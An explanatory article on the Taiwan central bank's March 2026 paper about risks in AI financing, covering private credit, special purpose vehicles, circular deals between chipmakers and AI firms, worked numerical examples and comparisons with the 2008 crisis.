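# Taiwan's central bank on the risks of private credit in AI financing

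## The central bank, the financing terms and the 2008 crisis

On 19 March 2026 the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) published *AI 企業融資疑慮與其他重大資產泡沫化事件之比較* (roughly, "Concerns about AI companies' financing compared with other major asset bubbles"). The 17-page paper uses six questions and answers to examine how companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) raise money for their data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the four cloud companies whose spending the central bank tracks, planned at least 630 billion dollars of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) for 2026, over 52 percent more than the year before. AI companies borrow part of the money for such spending, some of it through private credit, which means loans that funds, insurers and other non-banks make directly to companies and that nobody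 trades on a public market.

The central bank concluded that worries about AI financing should not be equated directly with the 2008 global financial crisis. It expected the risks in the AI supply chain to stay relatively limited and not to cause a systemic crisis, in which the financial system as a whole fails and cuts off credit to the economy. Its main reasons were that the largest AI firms have sound finances and that banks play a smaller part than in 2008, provided that non-bank lenders are not themselves borrowing heavily from banks.

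The central bank attributed the comparison with 2008 to "some" commentators and named none, but there are several candidates. Asia Asset Management's *Crisis looming over private credit?* (2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, had warned of "dumb stuff" in private credit that recalled the 2008 crisis. Ngoc Anh's *Private credit risks highlighted amid AI developments* (2026) reports that some observers found the recent troubles of Blue Owl Capital, an American private credit firm, "eerily similar" to what came before the crisis. In Taiwan, a Taipei Times (2025) editorial had complained three months earlier of AI companies that used separate legal vehicles to complete deals "while hiding debt off their balance sheets".

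Dimon complained about inexperienced lenders chasing returns, while the editorial's complaint was about debts that investors cannot see. The central bank took up the second complaint, pointing out that before 2008 financial firms had also set up separate companies to issue complicated securities.

### A paper for a press conference

The central bank's board meets every quarter to set interest rates, and the bank gives reporters background papers for the press conference that follows. The AI paper is chapter five of six in the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan)'s *央行理監事會後記者會參考資料* (2026) ("reference material for the press conference after the board meeting"). The other chapters cover the world economy, Taiwan's growth and prices, housing credit, American tariffs and the dollar. In the preface, the bank offered the AI chapter simply for the public's reference. It also condensed the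 chapter into six slides in *中央銀行理監事聯席會議外界關心之議題* (2026), a deck on "issues of outside concern". The bank's English selection, *Selected Issues from the Supplementary Materials for the 2026Q1 Post-Monetary Policy Meeting* (2026), contains only the chapters on the domestic outlook and housing credit.

The bank often uses these bundles to answer critics or calm an argument. In the previous one, *央行理監事會後記者會參考資料* (2025), the bank discussed warnings of an AI bubble and disputed at length *The Economist*'s charge that it had long held down the Taiwan dollar. A paper of this type probably leans towards reassurance, although the March chapter also includes a fairly long list of weaknesses in private credit.

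The central bank's comments on private credit did not require any bank or company to do anything differently. By contrast, on the same day it raised the limit on loans for a second home from 50 to 60 percent of the home's value, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Central bank ups GDP growth forecast, eases selective credit controls* (2026). Taiwanese banks have to follow that limit, which applied from the next day.

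The central bank's paper is also not a stress test, in which an authority assumes a shock and estimates what condition it would leave the banks in. *Bank Lending to Private Credit* (Berrospide, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a note by US Federal Reserve economists from which the central bank took several of its figures, applies this method on a small scale. In its scenario, all the private credit funds the economists could trace draw all their unused credit lines at the largest US banks at once. The banks would have to pay out another 36 billion dollars. Their core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, would stay at about 13.0 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and their easily sold assets would fall from 122 to 121 percent of the cash they might need in a month of stress. If private equity funds are included, the payout rises to 134 billion dollars and the two ratios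 would be 12.94 and 120 percent.

Berrospide and colleagues acknowledged that many other borrowers might draw on their credit lines in the same week, a weakness of their exercise. But the exercise has a shock, a calculation and a result that others can check. The central bank made no such calculation for AI financing. Its conclusion of "no systemic crisis" is a judgement based on historical comparisons and other people's numbers.

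### The financing terms

Suppose a taxi firm wants to buy 100 new cars at 30,000 dollars each, for a total of 3 million dollars.

Private credit is lending by funds that collect money from pension schemes and wealthy savers. A taxi firm, for example, may turn to such a fund if a bank is slow or unwilling to lend. According to the Taipei Times (2026), private credit became popular with small and medium-sized companies and with unlisted firms that had struggled to get bank loans, while investors liked the high yields. The fund and the borrower agree the terms between themselves. No exchange lists the loan, so it has no daily market price, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is going well.

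Leverage is the use of borrowed money to enlarge an investment. Suppose the firm puts in 600,000 dollars and borrows the other 2.4 million. If the resale value of the cars then drops by a tenth, the firm loses 300,000 dollars, which is half of its own money. If it had bought the cars without borrowing, it would have lost a tenth of its money. With the loan, a drop of a fifth would wipe out the firm's entire 600,000 dollars. Leverage increases gains in the same proportion, which is why people use it.

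The firm could instead set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle (SPV), that owns only the 100 cars. The SPV borrows the 2.4 million against the cars and rents them to the taxi firm by the month. If accounting rules let the firm treat the SPV as a separate business, the debt appears in the SPV's accounts and the firm reports only its rent. This is called off-balance-sheet financing. Whether the firm has shed the risk depends on what it has promised. It still carries much of the risk, even though its accounts no longer show it, if it has signed a ten-year lease that it cannot break or agreed to cover any shortfall when the cars are sold.

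The SPV can issue bonds to many investors instead of borrowing from a single fund, and repay them out of the rent on the cars. Each bond is then an asset-backed security (ABS), a bond repaid from the income of a defined pool of assets. Investors can hold a small piece of the pool and sell it on.

AI companies use their own SPVs in broadly the same way, with chips or a data centre in place of the taxis. Such arrangements, along with long-term debt, pay for a rising share of AI construction, according to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

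### From home loans to bonds

Before 2008 the pool held home loans. Many were subprime mortgages, which charged higher interest rates than usual to people with poor credit records and less ability to repay. Subprime loans made up about a fifth of new American mortgages in 2006, according to Finet's *私募信貸,AI,影子銀行*, an article on a Hong Kong financial site. The central bank says that a worldwide surplus of savings had pushed mortgage rates down, and that the US government was encouraging home ownership and helping poorer families with their deposits. Most people expected house prices to keep rising, in which case even a borrower who fell behind could sell the house and pay off the loan.

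The chain started when a household took out a mortgage on its house from a commercial bank or a specialised subprime lender. Financial institutions, mostly investment banks, then sold the mortgages they held to special purpose vehicles (SPVs) they had set up. Each SPV issued bonds backed by the monthly payments of thousands of households. These bonds, known as mortgage-backed securities (MBS), are asset-backed securities (ABS) with home loans in the pool. Some MBS were pooled to back further bonds, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, ordinary investors and other investment banks around the world bought these securities. Their money passed back along the chain to the original institution, which could lend it again.

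Selling loans made the institutions' accounts look healthier and reduced the capital they needed, since regulators require banks to hold capital against the loans on their books. It also gave them less reason to be careful, because a lender that makes a loan in order to sell it does not expect to still hold it when the borrower stops paying. The central bank noted that banks competed to lend and relaxed their checks on subprime borrowers.

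Besides designing and selling the bonds, the investment banks gave the SPVs liquidity lines, which are promises to lend them cash if they ran short. They also gave implicit guarantees, which are understandings, with no contract, that a sponsor will not let its vehicle fail. These two links mattered most for what happened next, because through them loans that had left the bank on paper could come back.

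### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than any real deal. An SPV buys a pool of mortgages worth $100 million and pays for it by selling two layers of bonds. The senior layer is $85 million and has first claim on the households' payments. The junior layer is $15 million, earns a higher interest rate, and takes the first losses. When a household defaults, the sale of its house recovers half the loan.

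| Share of the loans in default | Loss on the pool | Left of the junior layer | Left of the senior layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 million | 10 million | 85 million |
| 30 percent | 15 million | nothing | 85 million |
| 40 percent | 20 million | nothing | 80 million |

The junior layer takes the first $15 million of the pool's losses, and the senior layer takes any losses beyond that. Senior investors therefore lose nothing until almost a third of the loans go bad.

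Senior investors can lose more in a CDO than in the original mortgage pools. Suppose another SPV buys the junior layers of ten such pools, worth 150 million dollars in all, and divides them into a senior layer of 105 million and a junior layer of 45 million. If three of the pools lose their entire junior layers, the CDO loses 45 million dollars and its senior investors lose nothing. But if defaults reach just 10 percent in all ten pools, each pool passes on a loss of 5 million. The total loss of 50 million wipes out the CDO's junior layer and takes 5 million from the senior one. At 30 percent, the CDO's senior investors lose everything, while the senior layers of the original pools are still intact. The CDO's safety depended on the assumption that housing markets in different places would not fall at the same time.

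The bank that sponsored the first pool has so far lost nothing. If it has $8 million of capital and must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of loans, the original $100 million of mortgages took it to its limit. Selling them to the SPV got its cash back and freed its capital, and it has since lent out another $100 million.

Now 40 percent of the loans in the old pool default. The SPV had sold its senior layer as three-month notes, expecting investors to keep renewing them, but they decline. Nobody will pay a decent price for the mortgages, so the SPV draws on the bank's liquidity line to repay the investors their 85 million dollars. The bank is left with a claim of 85 million on a pool worth 80 million. Even without a liquidity line, the bank might well have bought the notes back at full price to protect its reputation with investors, which would have left it with the same claim.

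The bank writes off 5 million dollars. That leaves 3 million of capital under 180 million of loans, or 1.7 percent, when the required minimum is 8 percent. Unless someone puts in new capital, the bank can meet the requirement only by shrinking its loans to 37.5 million dollars. A loss of 20 million on mortgages it had sold has put the bank under pressure to withdraw more than 140 million of credit, most of it from customers who had nothing to do with housing. The example gets the direction of the effect right but exaggerates its size, because real banks have profits and other assets to fall back on and can sell things gradually.

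### The crisis

Actual events followed much the same course. US interest rates rose, house prices fell, and more and more subprime borrowers stopped paying. The crisis broke in August 2007. It spread abroad through the mortgage bonds that foreign institutions had bought and through dealings between banks in different countries.

The central bank lists financial firms that failed, were taken over or received government support in the 2008 crisis. JPMorgan Chase took over the investment bank Bear Stearns, and Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The British government nationalised Northern Rock. The US government rescued the insurer AIG and took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought mortgages from banks and sold them on as mortgage-backed securities. It also put capital into nine large financial firms, including Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. None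 of the five big American investment banks survived in its old form. Commercial banking groups absorbed Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which gave them access to emergency cash from the Federal Reserve.

The damage then spread to the wider economy. According to the central bank, falling asset prices reduce the value of the collateral behind bank loans and cause losses for the banks, which then lend less to protect their capital ratios. Companies that cannot borrow lay off workers or close, poorer households that cannot borrow spend less, and the recession becomes self-reinforcing. The central bank also cited research by the Bank for International Settlements on 24 advanced economies between 1980 and 2020, which found that recessions following a build-up of debt reduced output and raised unemployment more than ordinary recessions,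 and that the economies took longer to recover. After 2008, the main central banks, including those of the United States, Britain, the euro area and Japan, bought bonds on a large scale to revive their economies.

Banks appear at nearly every point in this history. They made the loans, sponsored the SPVs, promised them cash, and bought one another's bonds.

### Tighter bank rules and the growth of private credit

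Governments responded with Basel III, an international standard for bank capital and liquidity, and the United States also passed the Dodd–Frank Act. Some of the requirements directly address the weaknesses in the example. Under the rules that Berrospide and colleagues describe, a bank that commits to a credit line it cannot cancel must count part of the unused amount when it calculates its capital requirement. That part is half if the line runs for more than a year and a fifth if it is shorter. The bank must also hold easily sold assets equal to 40 percent of the unused amount for an ordinary line to a credit fund or similar non-bank, and 100 percent for a line that backs short-term notes like those the imaginary SPV issued. The bank in the example would today have to hold 85 million dollars of liquid assets from the day it made its promise, and much of the profit in the arrangement would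 disappear.

Companies still wanted to borrow. US guidance discouraged banks from lending to firms with high debt relative to their earnings, according to a researcher quoted in BNY Mellon's *The Inexorable Rise of Private Credit*, and the owners of such firms, often private equity funds, went to private lenders instead. In the central bank's view, companies in the AI supply chain did something similar when they turned to non-banks and the bond market for money that banks were less free to lend.

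The central bank charted the result: assets managed by US private credit funds rose from 264 billion dollars in 2009 to 1.406 trillion in mid-2024, more than a fivefold increase. Growth was slow at first, reaching 399 billion in 2015, and later sped up, especially between 2019 and 2021, when the total rose from 675 billion to 1.039 trillion. The figures come from Berrospide and colleagues, whose text gives 1.34 trillion for mid-2024. The chart shows that value for 2023, so one of the two mid-2024 figures is probably a mistake, but "about 1.4 trillion" is close enough.

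Some of this money has not been lent. The Federal Reserve's *Private Credit* (2024) gives a separate and slightly different series, in which private debt funds managed 262 billion dollars at the end of 2009, including 97.8 billion that investors had pledged but the funds had not yet lent.

In the same series, private debt grew from 41.5 billion dollars in 2000 to 189.3 billion in 2007, before regulators tightened the rules. That growth was faster in percentage terms than in any comparable period since, though it started from a small base. Tighter regulation, the usual explanation for the trend, therefore cannot have started it and at most kept it going.

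Economists disagree about how much bank regulation drove the growth of private credit. Berrospide and colleagues cite research by Chernenko, Erel and Prilmeier, who found that limits on bank lending to unprofitable and risky firms push those firms towards non-banks. They also cite Avalos, Doerr and Pinter, who found private credit more important in countries with stricter bank regulation, but also in those with low interest rates and inefficient banks. Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein take the opposing view. If private credit had grown only as an escape from capital requirements, one would expect its lenders to have thinner capital cushions than banks, but they have thicker ones. Debt funded about 53 percent of the assets of publicly traded business development companies (BDCs), US funds that lend mainly to smaller or private companies, in 2024. That was up from about 40 percent in 2017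 but far below the share at banks. On this view, banks found that they could earn more on risky companies by lending to the funds that lend to them.

The New York Fed has noted that when several American banks got into trouble in March 2023, larger companies preferred private lenders because they could be certain of getting the money.

By the third quarter of 2025, private debt funds held 54.7 percent of the US market and BDCs of various kinds held about 36.5 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Private Credit and Leveraged Loan Markets* (2026). Another 5.9 percent was in collateralised loan obligations, which are pools of company loans divided into senior and junior layers, much as the mortgages were.

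The European Central Bank has compared the size of US private credit, about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, with the $1.5 trillion of the old subprime mortgage market, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The similarity is striking but not very informative. Subprime losses were so destructive because they fell on institutions with very little capital, and the total size of a market doesn't show where its losses would fall.

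It is hard to establish how much bank lending supports private credit. The Boston Fed's *Could the Growth of Private Credit Pose a Risk to Financial System Stability?* concluded that bank loans had largely funded the industry's growth. Berrospide and colleagues, however, counted 56 billion dollars of outstanding bank loans to private credit funds at the end of 2024, only about 5 percent of the industry. Their data leave out smaller and foreign banks, and funds they could not identify by name. For BDCs alone, they estimated credit lines of about 87 billion dollars from all lenders, compared with 56 billion from the large US banks in their data. A similar adjustment might raise the 5 percent to 8, still far below what "largely" implies. Including private equity firms makes more difference, as the banks' commitments then come to about 322 billion dollars.

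The broadest measure covers US bank lending to all non-bank financial firms, not just private credit funds. Fifteen years ago, this lending was about 100 billion dollars, less than 1 percent of all bank loans. Leigh, Levin and Talbi (2026) found in *Bank Lending to Non-Bank Financial Intermediaries* that it had reached 1.7 trillion dollars, or 12 percent of all bank loans, by the first quarter of 2026.

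## 2023 to 2025: AI companies fund one another

The four large cloud companies spent about 148 billion dollars on capital expenditure in 2023 and 214 billion in 2024, according to the December 2025 background papers of the Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan). In 2025 the total nearly doubled. The central bank's March paper gives a figure for each company, in billions of dollars:

| Company | 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Increase |
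|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131.8 | 200 | 52 percent |
| Microsoft | 118.0 | 140 | 19 percent |
| Google | 91.4 | 175 to 185 | 91 to 102 percent |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115 to 135 | 59 to 87 percent |
| Total | 413.4 | 630 to 660 | 52 to 60 percent |

The central bank's headline figures for 2026 come from the bottom of the range.

In December the central bank had expected the four to spend about 380 billion dollars in 2025. Microsoft, whose figure rose from 91.3 to 118 billion, accounts for most of the difference between that and 413 billion. An error that large is unlikely with only one quarter left to forecast, so the two papers probably measure Microsoft's spending differently. Plans for 2026 did grow quickly. The December paper included a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that eight cloud companies, among them Oracle and three Chinese firms, would spend 602 billion dollars in 2026.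 Three months later, four of the eight together planned to spend more than that.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could pay for much of this out of their own income. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, needed the same chips and buildings but lacked the profits and credit ratings to finance them, so some of their suppliers offered to help.

### The "perpetual motion machine"

To explain the industry, the central bank used a comparison by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure (mainly data centres), models and applications. In an ordinary market, money flows down from the application layer. People pay for an application, its owner pays to use a model, the model's developer rents computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips.

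In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The central bank described this as "I invest money in you, you buy my product or service", and called it an AI "perpetual motion machine". One company can be supplier, customer, shareholder and lender at the same time. Nvidia comes close to filling all four roles. It sells chips to cloud companies, owns shares in some of them, rents computing power from cloud companies for its own research, and guarantees some of its customers' rent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026), tax specialists think revenue agencies may start to ask whether such companies count as related parties.

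The name "perpetual motion machine" does not quite fit the central bank's own diagram. Such a machine would run without any outside input, but the diagram shows money coming in from bond investors, banks, private credit funds and sovereign wealth funds. The loop needs this money because some of what circulates leaves in each round to pay for electricity, construction and the factories that make the chips.

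The Bank for International Settlements examined 1,246 AI companies and 972 investments between them, according to Jason Lee's article on a Korean site, *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* ("What are AI circular deals?", 2026). From 2021 to 2025, 55.2 percent of the investment that AI companies received came from other AI companies. In 16.1 percent of the investments between AI companies, the two companies also had a supply relationship. These circular deals made up 46.4 percent of the money, so they were much larger on average than the others. If the 55.2 and 46.4 percent figures both refer to value, about a quarter of all the money invested in AI companies came from a firm that was also their supplier or customer.

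### What happened to the deals

The central bank illustrated the loop with several named deals, which had reached very different stages when it published its paper in March.

Nvidia and CoreWeave are the simplest case. CoreWeave is a newer cloud company that rents out AI chips. Nvidia owns part of it, and CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips. Both the shareholding and the purchases exist. In its results for the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia added an expanded collaboration to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, which is a target. (Companies measure data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station.)

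In Meta's deal with AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, the customer instead gets shares in the supplier. Meta agreed in February 2026 to buy 6 gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips. In return, AMD issued Meta a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares later at a fixed price. Fortune (2026) reported that the price is one cent a share, so all the shares would cost Meta 1.6 million dollars. Fortune put the possible stake at 10 percent of AMD and the value of the chip deal at up to 100 billion dollars.

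Meta gets the shares in stages, the first batch after AMD ships the first gigawatt and later batches as Meta buys more. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, and Meta must meet technical and commercial conditions, according to ICT Business' *AMD signs major chip deal with Meta Platforms* (2026). Shipments were due to start in the second half of 2026, so when the central bank wrote about the deal, AMD had issued the warrant but Meta had not yet earned any shares. AMD hands over no cash. It gives Meta a large discount, which AMD's other shareholders pay for by owning a smaller part of the company. AMD had given OpenAI a warrant for the same number of shares at the same price in October 2025, so it has promised the two customers up to 320 million shares in total.

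Microsoft owned 27 percent of OpenAI by December 2025, according to the central bank, and OpenAI buys computing power from Microsoft. Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until OpenAI's technology officially qualifies as artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work). The central bank's March diagram also shows Amazon as a shareholder that sells computing power to OpenAI, but not how much Amazon invested.

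Of these deals, Nvidia's investment in OpenAI changed the most. Under a letter of intent the two companies signed on 22 September 2025, OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to 100 billion dollars as each gigawatt was installed. The central bank's December paper includes an estimate that a gigawatt costs about 50 billion dollars to build, including chips and land. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would cost about 500 billion dollars. Nvidia's full investment would have covered about a fifth of that, and OpenAI would have had to raise the other 400 billion or so elsewhere.

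The letter of intent was a plan, but many people read it as a deal. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had "agreed" to invest, as quoted in Smith's *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025). On 1 February 2026 Huang told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says*, 2026). Later that month Nvidia disclosed that it was "finalizing" an investment but could not promise to complete it (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026). The central bank's March paper still lists the staged investment as a working part of the loop and does not mention Huang's remark, made less than seven weeks earlier.

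Nvidia did become a shareholder in OpenAI, according to Lee, and its support then shifted to guarantees. In July 2026 The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) described a 250 billion dollar guarantee that would let OpenAI lease a data centre. It was the third version of Nvidia's support in under a year. In August Nvidia signed guarantees with a limit of 105 billion dollars, according to its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). If OpenAI defaults on its leases at a site in Ohio, Nvidia pays defined parts of the rent and power bills. The guarantees take effect in stages as nine data centres open, starting in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. They end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Francis's online map of these deals, *Is there an AI bubble?*, traces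 the same guarantee back to press reports of 600 billion dollars and notes that many of the map's headline figures still come from letters of intent.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, put 30 billion dollars into OpenAI's 110 billion dollar funding round of early 2026. Lee reports that it sent the final instalment of 10 billion dollars on 1 October 2026, using money from bonds it had sold in September. OpenAI received this as share capital, which it does not have to repay, but SoftBank still has to repay its bondholders. OpenAI's rent for the Ohio site will go to SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate.

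Outsiders have trouble tracing these funding deals. In October 2025, Morgan Stanley's *AI: Mapping Circularity* called for fuller disclosure of who funds whom. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bank for International Settlements also found the deals' terms poorly disclosed and saw a risk that companies might pledge the same asset to several lenders.

### One deal in the accounts

Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 billion dollars in a customer by buying new shares, and the customer spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. At a gross margin of 75 percent, the same as Nvidia's, the chips cost 2.5 billion dollars to make. The example ignores tax and overheads.

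Buying the shares is not an expense, because the chipmaker has swapped 10 billion of cash for shares worth 10 billion. The chip sale then brings the 10 billion back as revenue. After subtracting the cost of the chips, the chipmaker reports a profit of 7.5 billion, although its cash has fallen by 2.5 billion.

If the customer had paid with its own money, the chipmaker would have reported the same revenue and profit, but its cash would have risen by 7.5 billion. If one company had owned both businesses, its accounts would have shown no sale, only chips that cost 2.5 billion to make.

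Investors who judge demand for AI by orders see another 10 billion in demand. The order is genuine, since the chips are delivered and put into use, but it mostly shows that the chipmaker was willing to fund the purchase. It doesn't show whether anyone will pay to use the chips.

If enough people do, the customer earns back the cost of the chips, and the chipmaker's shares in it keep or increase their value. If they don't, the customer runs out of money, the shares become worthless, and the chipmaker writes off 10 billion. Its loss over the whole deal is 2.5 billion, the amount it spent making the chips.

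The revenue from the first year stays in the accounts because the sale did happen. The chipmaker records the loss later, as a loss on investments. By then the customer has also stopped ordering, so the chipmaker's sales fall at about the same time.

The result changes if the customer also borrows. Suppose a private credit fund lends it another 10 billion, and it buys 20 billion of chips that cost 5 billion to make. In billions of dollars, the chipmaker's position is then:

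| | Ordinary sale | Circular deal | Circular deal plus a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Profit on the sale | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Change in cash | +7.5 | -2.5 | +5 |
| Total profit or loss if the customer later fails | +7.5 | -2.5 | +5 |
| Possible loss for the credit fund | none | none | up to 10 |

With the loan, the chipmaker makes a net gain even if the customer fails and its shares are worthless. The credit fund may lose up to 10 billion, depending on how much used chips sell for when AI companies are failing.

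Parts of the example are visible in Nvidia's accounts. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held 99 billion dollars of shares in other companies, up from about 40 billion six months earlier, and had promised to invest another 25 billion. Gains on shares added 23.7 billion dollars to its pre-tax profit in those six months, a sixth of the total. Some of those gains came from shares in unlisted companies. Nvidia records such shares at cost and revalues them when it sees a comparable transaction at a different price, so a customer's next funding round can raise Nvidia's profit without bringing in any cash.

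It is harder to say how much of Nvidia's revenue depends on its own money. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) counted more than $70 billion of spending in the year to January 2026. That figure overstates circular deals because it includes $40.6 billion of "marketable securities", much of which was probably a way of storing cash. All the listed shares Nvidia held at the end of that year were worth only $17.7 billion, and it held far more than that in bonds. The $17.5 billion that went into private companies is a better guide, and equals about 8 percent of the year's $216 billion in revenue.

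The proportion has since risen. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent 42.4 billion dollars on shares of all kinds, equal to 24 percent of its revenue, compared with 1.4 percent in the same months of 2025. Some of the companies it invests in buy no chips, so 24 percent overstates how much money returns directly to Nvidia. But none of these percentages include guarantees, and a customer with Nvidia as a shareholder can borrow more from others, as in the last column of the table.

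Nvidia also supports customers without buying their shares. Under a scheme it started in 2026, certain cloud companies buy its systems and Nvidia promises to rent the computing power if nobody else does. These promises usually last six years and came to 36 billion dollars at the end of July. They shrink as other customers take up the capacity, and the cloud companies can sell it elsewhere at a better price. Nvidia therefore receives the revenue from the chips before it knows whether it will have to rent the computing power itself.

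### When supplier finance is sound

Suppliers lent to their customers long before AI. Car makers, for instance, lend to people who buy their cars. A supplier often understands the customer's business better than a bank does, and can find another use for the goods if the customer cannot pay.

Nvidia argues that smaller cloud companies and AI model developers have plenty of demand for computing power but lack the credit ratings to get long leases and cheap loans. Backing these companies, it says, allows sales that would otherwise come later or not at all. Nvidia expects the large cloud companies to keep arranging their own sites and power.

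Nvidia's accounts give this some support. A company that sold only through loops like the one in the example would lose cash on every sale. Nvidia's operations brought in 74.4 billion dollars in the six months to July 2026, and it had 32 billion left after everything it spent on shares. More than half of its data centre revenue in the latest quarter came from very large cloud customers, which mostly don't need its help. However, sales to other cloud companies, businesses and governments are growing faster, at 138 percent a year compared with 102 percent.

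Nvidia's customers are also taking a little longer to pay. The company normally expects payment shortly after delivery but gives some buyers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year. Customers' unpaid bills equaled about 51 days of sales in January 2026 and about 60 days in July. The increase is not alarming, but giving customers more time to pay is another form of supplier finance.

The cash figures show that customers paid Nvidia, but not where the customers got the money. A cloud company that borrows from a credit fund pays just as promptly as one that uses revenue from its own users. The defence therefore depends on the people and businesses that use AI.

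According to Lee, the Bank for International Settlements chose telecoms around 2000 as its precedent. At the time, equipment makers lent telephone companies the money to buy their equipment. Those networks had real users too. In its comparison with the dot-com bubble, Taiwan's central bank said companies had built too much before enough people were online and the software was ready. Supplier finance can worsen overbuilding even when everyone is honest, because it lets construction continue longer before anyone has to show that users will pay.

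Users pay for AI, in large and growing amounts. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had revenue of 17 billion dollars in its latest quarter, according to Francis's map, last updated in November 2026. It had also committed to 895 billion dollars of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with about half due before the end of 2030. That half comes to very roughly 110 billion dollars a year, compared with revenue of 68 billion a year at the latest rate. Demand of this size is clearly real rather than an accounting trick, but Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing fast for its suppliers to get paid.

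### The central bank's December 2025 paper

The central bank had written about these deals before March, in its papers for the board meeting of 18 December 2025. The third chapter covers the effect of AI on Taiwan's economy. Four of its six questions are about governments' AI plans and Taiwan's supply-chain role, exports and growth. Another is about share prices, and the last is about how the AI boom compares with the dot-com bubble.

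At that point the central bank called the arrangements "closed-loop" deals and introduced them favourably, as close cooperation between technology giants that speeds up the building of AI infrastructure. Its diagram shows OpenAI buying computing power from companies such as Oracle, which buy chips from Nvidia, which invests in OpenAI. The notes are more careful than those in the March paper, describing the Nvidia investment as a letter of intent and setting out the conditions on AMD's warrants for OpenAI.

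Near the end of the chapter, the central bank warned that the closed-loop deals were complicated in structure and that companies might use SPVs to keep debt out of their accounts. It added that if AI earned less than expected, the opacity of private credit, which some of the companies relied on, could worsen systemic risk. An earlier chapter, on the outlook for Taiwan, describes a more direct risk to the country. The deals had tied the supply chain more closely together, and if AI applications did not make enough money, the cloud companies would cut their spending and Taiwan's chip and server makers could lose orders.

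The central bank also collected warnings from other authorities. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that the AI boom relied less on debt than the dot-com boom did, but that heavy borrowing could enlarge losses if investor sentiment changed. In a Federal Reserve survey the same month, about 30 percent of respondents named a turn in sentiment about AI as a major risk to the financial system.

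The central bank "did not directly answer" whether a bubble was about to burst, according to the Taipei Times editorial. But the bank argued that the AI boom was healthier than the dot-com one, because share prices were lower relative to profits and most AI companies paid for their investments out of recurring, predictable revenue, whereas most dot-com companies had depended on venture capital and debt.

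That was a fair description of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not of OpenAI, which appears at the centre of the central bank's diagram and needed outside money for most of what it planned to build. The argument is also weaker than it looks for the chipmakers, because some of their revenue came from customers they had helped to fund.

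## 2023 to 2025: data centres and chips move off the balance sheet

In 2025, American technology companies sold a record 190 billion dollars of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Private credit lenders supplied another 170 billion for AI, up from 100 billion in 2023. The Central Bank of the Republic of China (Taiwan) took the 2025 figures from research by the Swiss bank UBS, cited in Reuters' *Five debt hotspots in the AI data centre boom* (2025). The 2023 figure comes from the central bank's financial stability report of May 2026. Project finance, in which lenders rely on the income of a single project, grew fastest, from 5 billion dollars in 2023 to 125 billion in 2025.

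The bond total depends on which companies are counted. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued more than 100 billion dollars of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short analysis in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Reuters' *AI spending spree drives global tech debt issuance to record high* (2025) put the bonds issued by all American technology firms at 341.8 billion dollars by early December, and those issued by technology firms worldwide at 428.3 billion. The UBS categories may also overlap, since a private lender can finance a single project, so adding them up could count some debt twice.

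The central bank was more concerned about off-balance-sheet financing than about ordinary bonds, and illustrated it with deals by Meta and CoreWeave.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Hyperion is a campus of about 2 gigawatts that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta and funds run by Blue Owl formed a joint venture to own it, in which Blue Owl's funds hold 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. Meta (2025) put the cost at about 27 billion dollars for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, a list that does not include chips. Meta contributed land and half-finished construction. Blue Owl's funds contributed about 7 billion dollars in cash, and Meta took out about 3 billion.

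Blue Owl raised most of its share by borrowing. A company called Beignet Investor LLC sold 27.3 billion dollars of bonds, which S&P rated A+ (S&P Global Ratings, *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*), one notch below Meta's own rating. The bond manager PIMCO was the leading buyer, and BlackRock bought more than 3 billion dollars' worth. Fortune (2025) called the bond sale the largest private debt offering ever.

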